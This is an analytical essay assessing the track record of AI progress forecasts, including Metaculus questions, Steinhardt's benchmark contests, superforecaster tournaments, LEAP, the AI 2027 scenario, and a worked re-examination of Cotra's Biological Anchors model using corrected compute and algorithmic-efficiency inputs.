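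In 2023, Metaculus reviewed the 152 AI questions that had resolved on its site. A critic had used a subset of them to argue that the crowd was close to chance on yes-or-no questions, with a Brier score of 0.237. On all 64 yes-or-no questions, the crowd scored better, at 0.207. In a simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The result is therefore compatible with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to establish it.

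On the 88 numerical questions, the crowd's average CRPS was 0.096, while a uniform guess would have scored 0.172. The crowd got 44% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score, compared with 17% on the yes-or-no questions, where the baseline was a forecast of 50%. The difference may only mean that the uniform guess was easier to beat. One reader also pointed out that Metaculus was grading itself. The review is weak evidence on whether anyone foresaw AI's abilities because it included questions about laws, funding and company strategy.

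### Steinhardt's contests

Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley had created MATH, a benchmark of problems from mathematics contests. In August 2021 Steinhardt set up a contest to forecast the best scores on MATH, MMLU and two image and video benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Forecasters submitted their predictions on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities.

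*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 68%. Both results were in the far tails of their forecasts. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than they expected, but recognition of images altered to fool the system improved more slowly than expected.

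The MATH result came out on the day of the deadline. The previous best score was about 7%, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the forecast about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low.

Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty people could express, which may have made the MMLU miss look worse. But the surprise on MATH was real. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score separately, and they used software without that limit. They gave only about a 25% chance that even the 2026 score would be above 50.3%.

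Steinhardt thought machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, but he based this only on conversations and his own published surprise. Sarma and colleagues later wrote that the contests had found that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress, although the finding about experts in the first year was only an impression.

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score that June was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. Metaculus did about equally well. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again, although they had a month longer to answer. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, and finally Hypermind.

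Steinhardt's ranking rests on two benchmarks. The tournament had also asked about scores in 2024, which nobody knew yet, so he used Metaculus's latest forecast in place of the outcome. On those questions, he was judging the tournament's participants by how far they disagreed with one of the forecasters he ranked first.

### Superforecasters on AI and on climate

The real outcomes later supported Steinhardt's ordering of the two groups. Participants in the 2022 tournament made their forecasts between June and October of that year, and 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute highlights four outcomes on AI. These are the probabilities that each group had given them:

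| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are the chances each group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened, an unbiased group's figures would average about 50% over many questions. Both groups' figures were well below 50%, and the superforecasters' were much lower.

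Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, apparently because the superforecasters' lower expectations of technological progress hurt their accuracy on AI but helped it on climate. For example, experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected far too much from machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, though the superforecasters were closer.

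Combining forecasts helped more than choosing the right group of forecasters. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the medians were more accurate than simply extending the trend.

The AI results come from a narrow set of four questions. Three are about scores on language-model benchmarks, and two of the four are about mathematics. All the forecasts were made shortly before ChatGPT came out.

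### What enthusiasts expected of 2025

The 421 people who took AI Digest's survey for 2025 were an unusual group, drawn mostly through social media and a newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 there would be machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, like human extinction. Most had some experience in AI, but usually no more than five years.

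Ten of the survey's eleven questions resolved. Among the five benchmarks, the median forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified, 13 too low for OSWorld and 20 too low for Cybench, where the best score rose from 35% to 82%. According to Epoch AI, many people expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. That expectation was a mistake about companies' incentives more than about AI.

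The forecasts were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. OpenAI raised its risk ratings for cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The median forecasts for these changes were 60%, 65% and 30%, respectively. Their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. The median forecast for the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem was 2%, about three times the actual figure.

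Revenue was the largest miss. The median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But if they had applied the same growth to the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, they would still have reached only about $22 billion.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third, made similar errors. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, a pattern she called the reverse of the conventional wisdom.

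The survey's main weakness is the makeup of its sample. However, participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest and were still, surprisingly, about as accurate. A good score for 2025 is therefore little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to believe.

### LEAP and Todd's scorecard

The Forecasting Research Institute chose its participants more carefully for LEAP, which began in June 2025. The panel has 339 experts (119 in AI policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts' forecasts differed little by profession. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that only 7.8% of comparisons between the four expert groups were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of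 comparisons.

Many of LEAP's questions are about 2030 or 2040, but AI has already progressed faster than some of the answers predicted. Only 23% of the experts, and 6% of the public, expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Epoch AI declared the hardest level saturated in September 2026. If the panel's organisers accept that, more than three-quarters of the experts predicted saturation over four years too late.

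Todd, a panel member, scored its forecasts in October 2026 and found the same kind of error on other questions. The panel's typical forecast was that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Its typical forecast for AI reaching an 80% time horizon of three hours was the end of 2026, but AI reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. Todd himself forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. That was well above the panel's average, but the best system had reached 53% a year before the deadline.

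In three of Todd's own five forecasts, the outcome fell within his range, and the other two forecasts were much too low. Like most forecasters, he also expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and he considers that forecast correct.

Todd scored many of these forecasts before their deadlines, which tends to make forecasters look as if they underestimated the pace of progress. The only forecast that Todd thought might prove too high, $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, was still open. But early scoring doesn't explain the errors in the forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, which had already failed by wide margins.

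Todd considers company leaders only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who assumed their six-month promises would take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. That fits Amodei's forecast about code, at least at Anthropic. But the rule is generous, since it allows a forecast up to three times its stated time. In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Under Todd's rule, that forecast couldn't be judged wrong until 2034. The rule also describes a period when language models were improving quickly, and it would have failed badly for Musk's robotaxis.

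### Grading a scenario by its speed

*AI 2027* is a scenario rather than a set of separate probabilities, so its authors graded it differently. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland said they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Vaguer statements would have been more likely to come true, but the authors thought it more useful to work out specific possibilities. Simply counting correct predictions would penalise them for being specific.

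Lifland and Kokotajlo instead compared how far the world had moved with how far the scenario said it would move. For a quantity that both start from the same value, the pace multiplier is

$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{actual value} - \text{starting value}}{\text{forecast value} - \text{starting value}}$$

The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, and the actual score was 74.5%. In percentage points, that gives

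$$\frac{74.5 - 72}{85 - 72} = \frac{2.5}{13} \approx 0.19$$

Progress on this benchmark was therefore about a fifth as fast as forecast, or 0.16 times as fast if the scores are measured in log-odds. Other predictions were much more accurate. For example, the scenario put OpenAI's revenue at $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion.

The score for one prediction depended on whether it was judged by the published graph, which contained an error, or by the curve that the forecasting model actually implied. The 80% time horizon had grown at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, so the forecast would look too optimistic by that measure, but at 1.04 times the pace of the corrected curve, which would make it look almost exactly right.

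The headline figure also depended on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. If those seven had a multiplier of 1 and the other eight, two in each of four categories, had 0.5, the average would be 0.73 over predictions and 0.60 over the five categories. The real averages, 75% and about 65%, differ for the same reason. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure because they were less uncertain about the growth in computing power than about what it would enable AI to do.

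In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the figure to 70–90%. Part of the increase reflects faster progress, but the update also dropped some predictions about computing power and the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one with a multiplier of 0.19. Removing a single multiplier of 0.19 from a set of 15 that averages 0.75 raises the average to 0.79.

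Three months later they thought the scenario had been too slow in one important respect. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario, whereas in February it had been well behind. Both comparisons rest on estimates because nobody can measure the speed-up directly. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

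The scenario's qualitative predictions are harder to grade. The scenario gave its leading American company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but by early 2026 the authors put the real lead at two months at most. The scenario also predicted that China would have combined its AI projects by the middle of the year, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* counts as a miss. The authors gave themselves credit for some descriptions that were already true when they published, though they admitted these were easy. None of the grades tests the scenario's central claim, that AI would take over AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027.

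### Where the collections agree

The table sorts the results by the direction of the error.

| Collection | Resolved | Higher or earlier than forecast | Lower or later than forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament | 69 of 111 | Benchmarks | Computing power, number of papers |
| All Metaculus AI questions | 152 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2022 | 4 | MATH, MMLU, video recognition | Recognising altered images |
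| Steinhardt's contest, 2023 | 2 | MMLU, especially for Hypermind | MATH, slightly, for Steinhardt himself |
| 2022 tournament | 38 of 172, with four highlighted on AI | All four on AI | Climate technology |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | 10 of 11 | Cybench, OSWorld, revenue, risk ratings | SWE-bench Verified, public concern |
| LEAP, as Todd scored it | A few of many | FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizon, AI-assisted work, revenue | None so far |
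| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | 15 numerical predictions | OpenAI's revenue, slightly | SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's valuation, AI's help with research |

The most consistent result is that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores. The main exception is SWE-bench Verified, where faulty tasks may have held the scores down.

The Metaculus tournament results also suggested that AI advances quickly on benchmarks while its effects on the world lag behind. Later results only partly support this. The public worried less about technology than forecasters expected, and employment changed little, but revenue exceeded nearly everyone's forecasts. Whether forecasts of "real-world impact" were too high or too low therefore depends on which measure the grader uses.

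Forecasters also fall into a rough order by how much progress they expected. The public expected the least, followed by superforecasters, experts and AI Digest's volunteers. Company leaders and *AI 2027* predicted the most. Since 2025, AI's abilities have mostly improved faster than the typical expert forecast and somewhat more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. AI Digest's volunteers, whose forecasts fell in between, came closest on benchmarks.

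The largest misses came from forecasts made in 2021 and 2022. After those surprises, people forecast 2025 more accurately, at least if they followed AI closely. Todd says his own forecasts also improved after he recognised in late 2025 that the faster trend since 2024 was continuing. The panel's forecasts for 2026 were again too low.

### Volunteers, questions and shared surprises

Forecasts clearly depend on who takes part. AI Digest's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% by the end of 2025. In August 2025, with several more months of evidence, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and most of the LEAP panel expected less. Part of this gap may come from the starting figure, because AI Digest's respondents saw OpenAI's own high score for o3. But much of it probably arises because AI Digest's respondents follow an AI newsletter, while the LEAP panel includes economists and policy researchers.

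However, people who volunteer to forecast AI probably expect more from it than people who don't, so volunteering can't explain why most groups' forecasts were too low. A more representative group would have been further off. Steinhardt suspects another selection effect, that experts who register a forecast are more likely to be right than those who don't. He also thinks they try harder on a registered forecast than in casual conversation.

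The choice of questions is a stronger rival explanation. Forecasters are drawn to benchmarks on which AI does badly and companies want to do better, which are also the conditions for rapid progress. In Steinhardt's first contest, the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast measured resistance to deliberate tricks, which probably mattered less to companies than mathematics or general knowledge. Forecasters may therefore have underestimated progress only on the tests that companies were trying to pass. The revenue results count against this explanation, because a company can't raise its revenue by training on test questions.

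Shared surprises are the biggest problem, because they make the collections look more independent than they are. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contests and the 2022 tournament, and FrontierMath appears in both the AI Digest survey and LEAP. The same growth in AI companies' revenue counts against AI Digest's forecasters, the superforecasters on LEAP and, to a small extent, *AI 2027*. A reader who saw several projects report that AI had beaten the forecasts might think they had tested separate predictions, when many of them had been surprised by the same events.

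Allowing for the overlap, the forecasts cover perhaps three separate periods. In the first, language models grew rapidly up to GPT-4 in 2023. In the second, reasoning models arrived in late 2024 and dominated 2025. In the third, starting in 2026, AI may have begun to speed up its own development. If forecasters were unbiased, and as likely to be too high as too low in each period, their errors would go the same way in all three periods one time in four.

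AI progress was also fast in all three periods, so someone who always expects rapid progress would look good in this record even if they couldn't tell a fast year from a slow one. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

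## Wrong inputs or a wrong model

Forecasters who keep underestimating AI may have a wrong model of how it progresses, or they may have a good enough model but bad inputs. Bad inputs are easier to fix, so anyone deciding whether to trust a method again needs to know which problem caused the errors.

Suppose a driver expects to average 60 miles an hour and predicts that a 300-mile trip will take five hours, but it takes six. If the car averaged 50, the method was fine and the speed was wrong, since 300 divided by 50 is six. If the car averaged 60 on the road and the driver stopped an hour for lunch, the true speed still gives five hours, because the method left out stops.

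The same substitution test works for any forecast calculated from stated inputs. The evaluator puts the true inputs into the old model and checks whether the error disappears. Most AI forecasts can't be tested this way, because survey answers and remarks on stage come without a calculation. The best-known exception is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report for Open Philanthropy. It gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". Many people who follow the field now think that date is about twenty years too late.

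### How Cotra got to 2050

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra's report treats computation as a key bottleneck. The report assumes that transformative AI will arrive when somebody can afford enough computation to train it, so Cotra had to estimate how much computation that would take and how fast the affordable amount would grow.

Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra used comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Most of them started from an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. Cotra assumed that a neural network would need about as much to run, then estimated how much it would take to train one. The answer depended on whether the system had to plan over seconds, weeks or years. Another anchor was the total computation done by animal nervous systems during evolution. She gave the anchors a combined weight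 of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all too low.

The affordable amount depends on how much developers spend, how cheap computation is and how well their algorithms use it. If a better algorithm gets the same result from half the computation, it helps as much as doubling the hardware. Effective compute combines all three:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{dollars} \times \text{operations per dollar} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

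OpenAI had trained GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, with about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The gap to transformative AI was roughly twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. If effective compute multiplies by *g* every year, closing that gap takes

$$\frac{\ln(10^{12})}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

At 3.6x a year, this comes to 21.6 years, which gives 2042 rather than 2050. The difference arises because Cotra expected growth to slow. She had spending on the largest training run rising from about $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion by 2025, and then doubling only about every two and a half years. If hardware and algorithms also double at that pace, effective compute grows about 2.3x a year. Five years at 3.6x and the rest at 2.3x takes until about 2050. (The report itself used a probability distribution for the computation needed, so this is a simplified version.)

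When Cotra posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* on a forum, she wrote that she had concentrated on the structure and that the estimates were "very much in flux".

### Putting in the measured growth

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model by adding the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Two years later, a writer known as johncrox put Epoch AI's newer estimates into Davidson's model. Alexander (2026) used the results in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* to explain what had gone wrong with Cotra's forecast.

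Alexander concludes that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices but badly wrong about algorithms, which they expected to become 1.3x as efficient each year. The real figure was about 3x. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. She lowered the resulting estimate of 1.7x a year, reasoning that researchers can make faster progress on a narrow, well-defined task than on a broad one. Alexander says later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet-level image recognition.

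The table applies his figures to the gap of twelve orders of magnitude, correcting one input at a time. The 2.8x for training computation isn't in his post but follows from his other figures.

| Annual growth | Training computation | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson expected | 2.8x | 1.3x | 3.6x | 21.6 |
| Only computation corrected | 3.6x | 1.3x | 4.7x | 17.9 |
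| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8x | 3.0x | 8.3x | 13.1 |
| Both corrected | 3.6x | 3.0x | 10.7x | 11.7 |

Algorithms account for most of the error, as Alexander says. Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6x growth in effective compute, and the actual growth in training computation alone was coincidentally also 3.6x.

The post by johncrox gives different totals, with actual growth of about 12x a year and expected growth of 2.5x. Both writers use 3x a year for algorithms, so their figures for actual growth differ only because johncrox uses 4–5x a year for training computation. They may have taken Epoch AI's estimates at different times. The expected 2.5x comes from the settings of Davidson's model, whereas Alexander's 3.6x roughly fits what Cotra expected for the early 2020s. Closing the gap takes 30.2 years at 2.5x and 11.1 years at 12x. The two posts' results differ by almost nine years for the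 old forecast but by only about half a year for the corrected one.

Alexander also reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's growth figures, but those figures account for only about half of the change from the model's original date of about 2040 (Alexander has 2043). With the new growth figures alone, the model gives late 2034. But johncrox also lowered the computation needed to automate the whole economy from 10<sup>36</sup> operations to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup>, which moves the date to late 2028. He based the lower number on his own estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which he admitted was hard to ground in evidence. The 2030 in his summary is an average over three scenarios, which give dates from 2026 to 2035.

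The substitution removes much of the difference between the old forecast and current ones, but moving the date all the way to 2030 requires a second correction that nobody has measured. The growth figures are also partly a forecast, because effective compute grew by about six orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2026, at 10.7x a year, and the corrected date assumes another six at the same rate. Limits on spending may prevent that, and johncrox expected growth to slow from 2025.

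### An input that depends on the output

Researchers can't measure algorithmic progress independently of what AI systems can do. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the usual definition, under which better software needs less computation to reach the same level of ability. Researchers therefore measure what systems can do and how much computation went into them, and they count the improvement that computation doesn't explain as algorithmic progress.

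Any error in the estimate of training computation then changes the estimate of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose everyone believes that a system took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and its developer reveals that it took 10<sup>26</sup>. The system performs the same as before, so the estimate of its algorithmic efficiency must triple.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's internal trends (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that outsiders often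 overestimated training compute. Outsiders had little public information to work from, since Costa's audit found no public estimate for any closed system released in 2026.

An increase from GPT-3's 10<sup>23</sup> operations to 10<sup>26</sup> in six years is growth of at most 3.2x a year. At Epoch AI's rate of 3.6x, the total would have passed 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Kaplan's disclosure therefore makes Cotra's figure for computation look better and her figure for algorithms worse. The comparison is rough because it uses models from two companies. Vladimir Nesov also pointed out, in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that a statement about "most" models would still be true if the largest ones had used more.

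Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies also need it to run experiments and generate training data. Cotra's formula multiplies computation by algorithmic efficiency as if they were independent. But if companies find better algorithms by running more experiments, a shortage of hardware would slow growth in both.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The 3x figure comes from data on 2012–2023 and covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale and infers efficiency from the scores, estimates about 6x. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast developers learn to match an existing system with less computation, and gets 16–60x a year for 2023–2025. A commenter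 on the LessWrong version objected that this result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms, so almost any later model looked efficient by comparison.

With training computation growing 3.6x a year from 2020, the gap closes in about 2032 if algorithms improve 3x a year, 2029 at 6x, 2027 at 16x and 2025 at 60x. The last date has passed without transformative AI. These rates of algorithmic improvement measure different things and mostly cover only part of the period, so none of them is simply the true input. Someone defending the old model could pick whichever rate gives a believable date.

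An algorithm's benefit can depend on how much computation a developer has. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency by 1.1x in a training run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations and by 4x in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. Real cases seem to be common. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* reports experiments in which two such innovations account for 91% of the gains at the scale of today's largest runs. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data.

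Anyone who measured efficiency in small runs would have missed most of those gains. The error is in the model as well as the number, because no single rate of algorithmic progress applies at every scale. A forecaster can reduce the error by measuring efficiency on the largest runs available, but efficiency may still change as runs grow.

### Other ways to arrive at 2030

Alexander checks the corrected forecast of 2030 by noting that it "matches the current vibes", which only compares it with other forecasts. Transformative AI had not arrived by December 2026, so neither 2030 nor Cotra's headline date of 2050 has been proved wrong yet, though her growth figures have.

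The corrected model could also give the right date by luck. Suppose the true gap is fifteen orders of magnitude instead of twelve, and algorithms improve 6x a year instead of 3x. Closing the gap would then take 11.2 years, close to the 11.7 years that the two wrong figures give. An arrival in 2031 would seem to confirm the model even though both inputs were far off.

Critics had already complained about errors that cancel inside the report. More than 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor came from nematodes, which are tiny worms. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors offset each other, leaving an average close to the most plausible anchor, which is a human brain planning over hours or days. A reply on the forum LessWrong argues that an absurdly high estimate is still a problem even if an absurdly low one balances it. If the process behind the anchors produced the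 nematode figure, its other results deserve suspicion too.

According to the reply, multiplying rough guesses often works. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in random directions, their product should typically be off by less than a factor of five. But this breaks down when one guess is far worse than the others, and the writer's own example, an estimate of the number of US car dealerships, was off by a factor of ten. Growth rates are especially risky because their errors compound. A forecaster who assumes growth of 1.3x a year when the true rate is 3x will be about 150 times too low after six years.

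Another correction to the report, by a forum commenter, also gives a median of about 2030. The commenter kept all of Cotra's growth figures and changed only her estimate of the computation needed, replacing it with one the commenter found reasonable. In the simplified version of the model, that means a gap of about 4.6 orders of magnitude, which would have closed by about 2025 at the growth Epoch AI measured. It evidently didn't, so the measured growth is evidence against this correction. The test can therefore rule out some explanations, though it can't yet confirm one.

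A reader of Alexander's post suggested that social pressure may have largely fixed Cotra's answer in advance. On this view, if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable-sounding date. The reader described this as ordinary motivated thinking and explicitly not deceit. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom, since only one usable study of algorithmic progress existed. She knew of a second, which suggested similar or slightly slower progress. The reader pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update, which moved her median to about 2040, made roughly five changes, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress. So in 2020 she could have defended an earlier date.

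The arithmetic supports Alexander on the main input. If Cotra had used the study's 1.7x a year without lowering it, the gap would have taken 18 years to close instead of 21.6. Her adjustment moved the forecast date later, but her evidence would have given a late date anyway. It is harder to rule out bias in the other choices, because a forecaster can settle on a comfortable answer without noticing.

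### Did reasoning models break the model?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, objected in 2021 that the whole method was unsound. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected a change of approach that a steady rate of algorithmic progress couldn't represent. According to Alexander, he had in mind something like the change that made it possible to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920. He also argued that if the existing approach would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first.

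Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050 but wrong about the reason, because the existing approach worked sooner. He considers reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, too small a change to explain much of the error in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude.

The LessWrong reply calls reasoning models exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training computation as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used at most about 10 times as much as GPT-4. GPT-5 improved largely by working on each problem for longer. One commenter defended Cotra, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how much of it companies can use.

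Figures in Kaplan's article support the reply. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before later training, so lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 have almost the same loss, at 0.904 and 0.902. On Anthropic's internal index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss of 0.876 but scores 137, so a forecaster who tracked pretraining loss alone would have wrongly ranked it above o3. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4–10 times faster since the start of 2026, without a similar acceleration in ability.

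Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of ability rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The blogger nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress in OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and in Anthropic's only in late 2025, each by a factor of about two. That would make sense if both companies got the same boost, at different times, from training models to reason.

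This acceleration matters more than Alexander allows, though it doesn't overturn his conclusion. If ability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace from April 2024 moves the corrected date from about 2032 to about 2028. Those four years matter a lot to anyone making plans now, but they are few compared with the 18 years between 2032 and 2050.

Whether this counts as a wrong input or a wrong model depends on what "algorithmic progress" includes. Cotra's report allowed separately for breakthroughs that would make an impossible project feasible. Her defenders can count reasoning models as steady progress or as a breakthrough, and keep her model either way. But if every later invention fits one of these categories, the model can never fail the substitution test, so passing it is only weak evidence that the model is right.

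The LessWrong reply concludes that Yudkowsky won the argument because his forecast was better. He was probably right that 2050 was too late, but that is much easier to get right than a date. Cotra's report let other people find the faulty figure, replace it and measure the effect, which nobody can do with an argument that contains no figures.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, gives a clearer case of a wrong model. It moved the group's median for the full automation of coding three to five years later. The old model gave 2027 or 2028, and the new one gave 2032. Most of the change came from a different way of modelling how AI speeds up AI research, and less came from new evidence, so updating the old model's inputs would not have produced the new date.

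### Forecasting the parts separately

Forecasters can make this kind of check easier by publishing each input as a forecast with its own deadline. Forecasts of the cost of the largest training run, for example, could be checked in 2025 instead of 2050. Cotra expected $1 billion by 2025, while the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave high-end estimates of about $70 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train. If no secret run cost more, Cotra's forecast was too high by a factor of 2.5 and the superforecasters' estimates were too low by a factor of nearly six.

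Separate inputs can also show what people disagree about. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the superforecasters' figures for hardware prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, which gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75%. Most of their disagreement with Cotra was therefore about something else, such as how much computation transformative AI needs or whether computation is the right thing to count.

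Conditional forecasts deal with that part. A forecaster might give a 30% chance that effective compute will grow at least 10x a year until 2030, a 70% chance of some milestone by then if it does, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability of the milestone is

$$0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.35$$

If growth is fast, the scorer can use the 70% to test the model and the 30% to test the input.

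| Growth is fast and the milestone | Brier score, overall forecast (35%) | Brier score, conditional forecast (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives by 2030 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Doesn't arrive | 0.12 | 0.49 |

In the first row, the overall score looks poor even though the forecaster understood well what fast growth would bring. In the second, the overall score is good because two errors cancelled out. The drawback is that nobody can score the 20%, because its condition never occurred.

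Forecasts should also give their inputs as ranges. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticised Cotra's report for using single values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency, which made it overconfident. The input she had researched least needed the widest range. If training computation grows 2.8x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows between 1.2x and 3x a year, closing the gap takes between 13 and 23 years. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as soon as most forecasters now expect, and using a range like that would have raised the probability.

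An input needs resolution criteria, like any other forecast. "Algorithms will become 3x as efficient each year" could turn out to be right, or wrong by a factor of 20, depending on the size of the training run, which ability researchers hold fixed, and whether they count post-training.

None of these steps reveals what a model has left out. Lifland allowed for such omissions when the *AI 2027* group's earlier model gave December 2028 as the date for AI that codes better than any human. He put his own median at 2030 because he suspected the model had faults he couldn't identify, and he later said he was glad he had made the adjustment.
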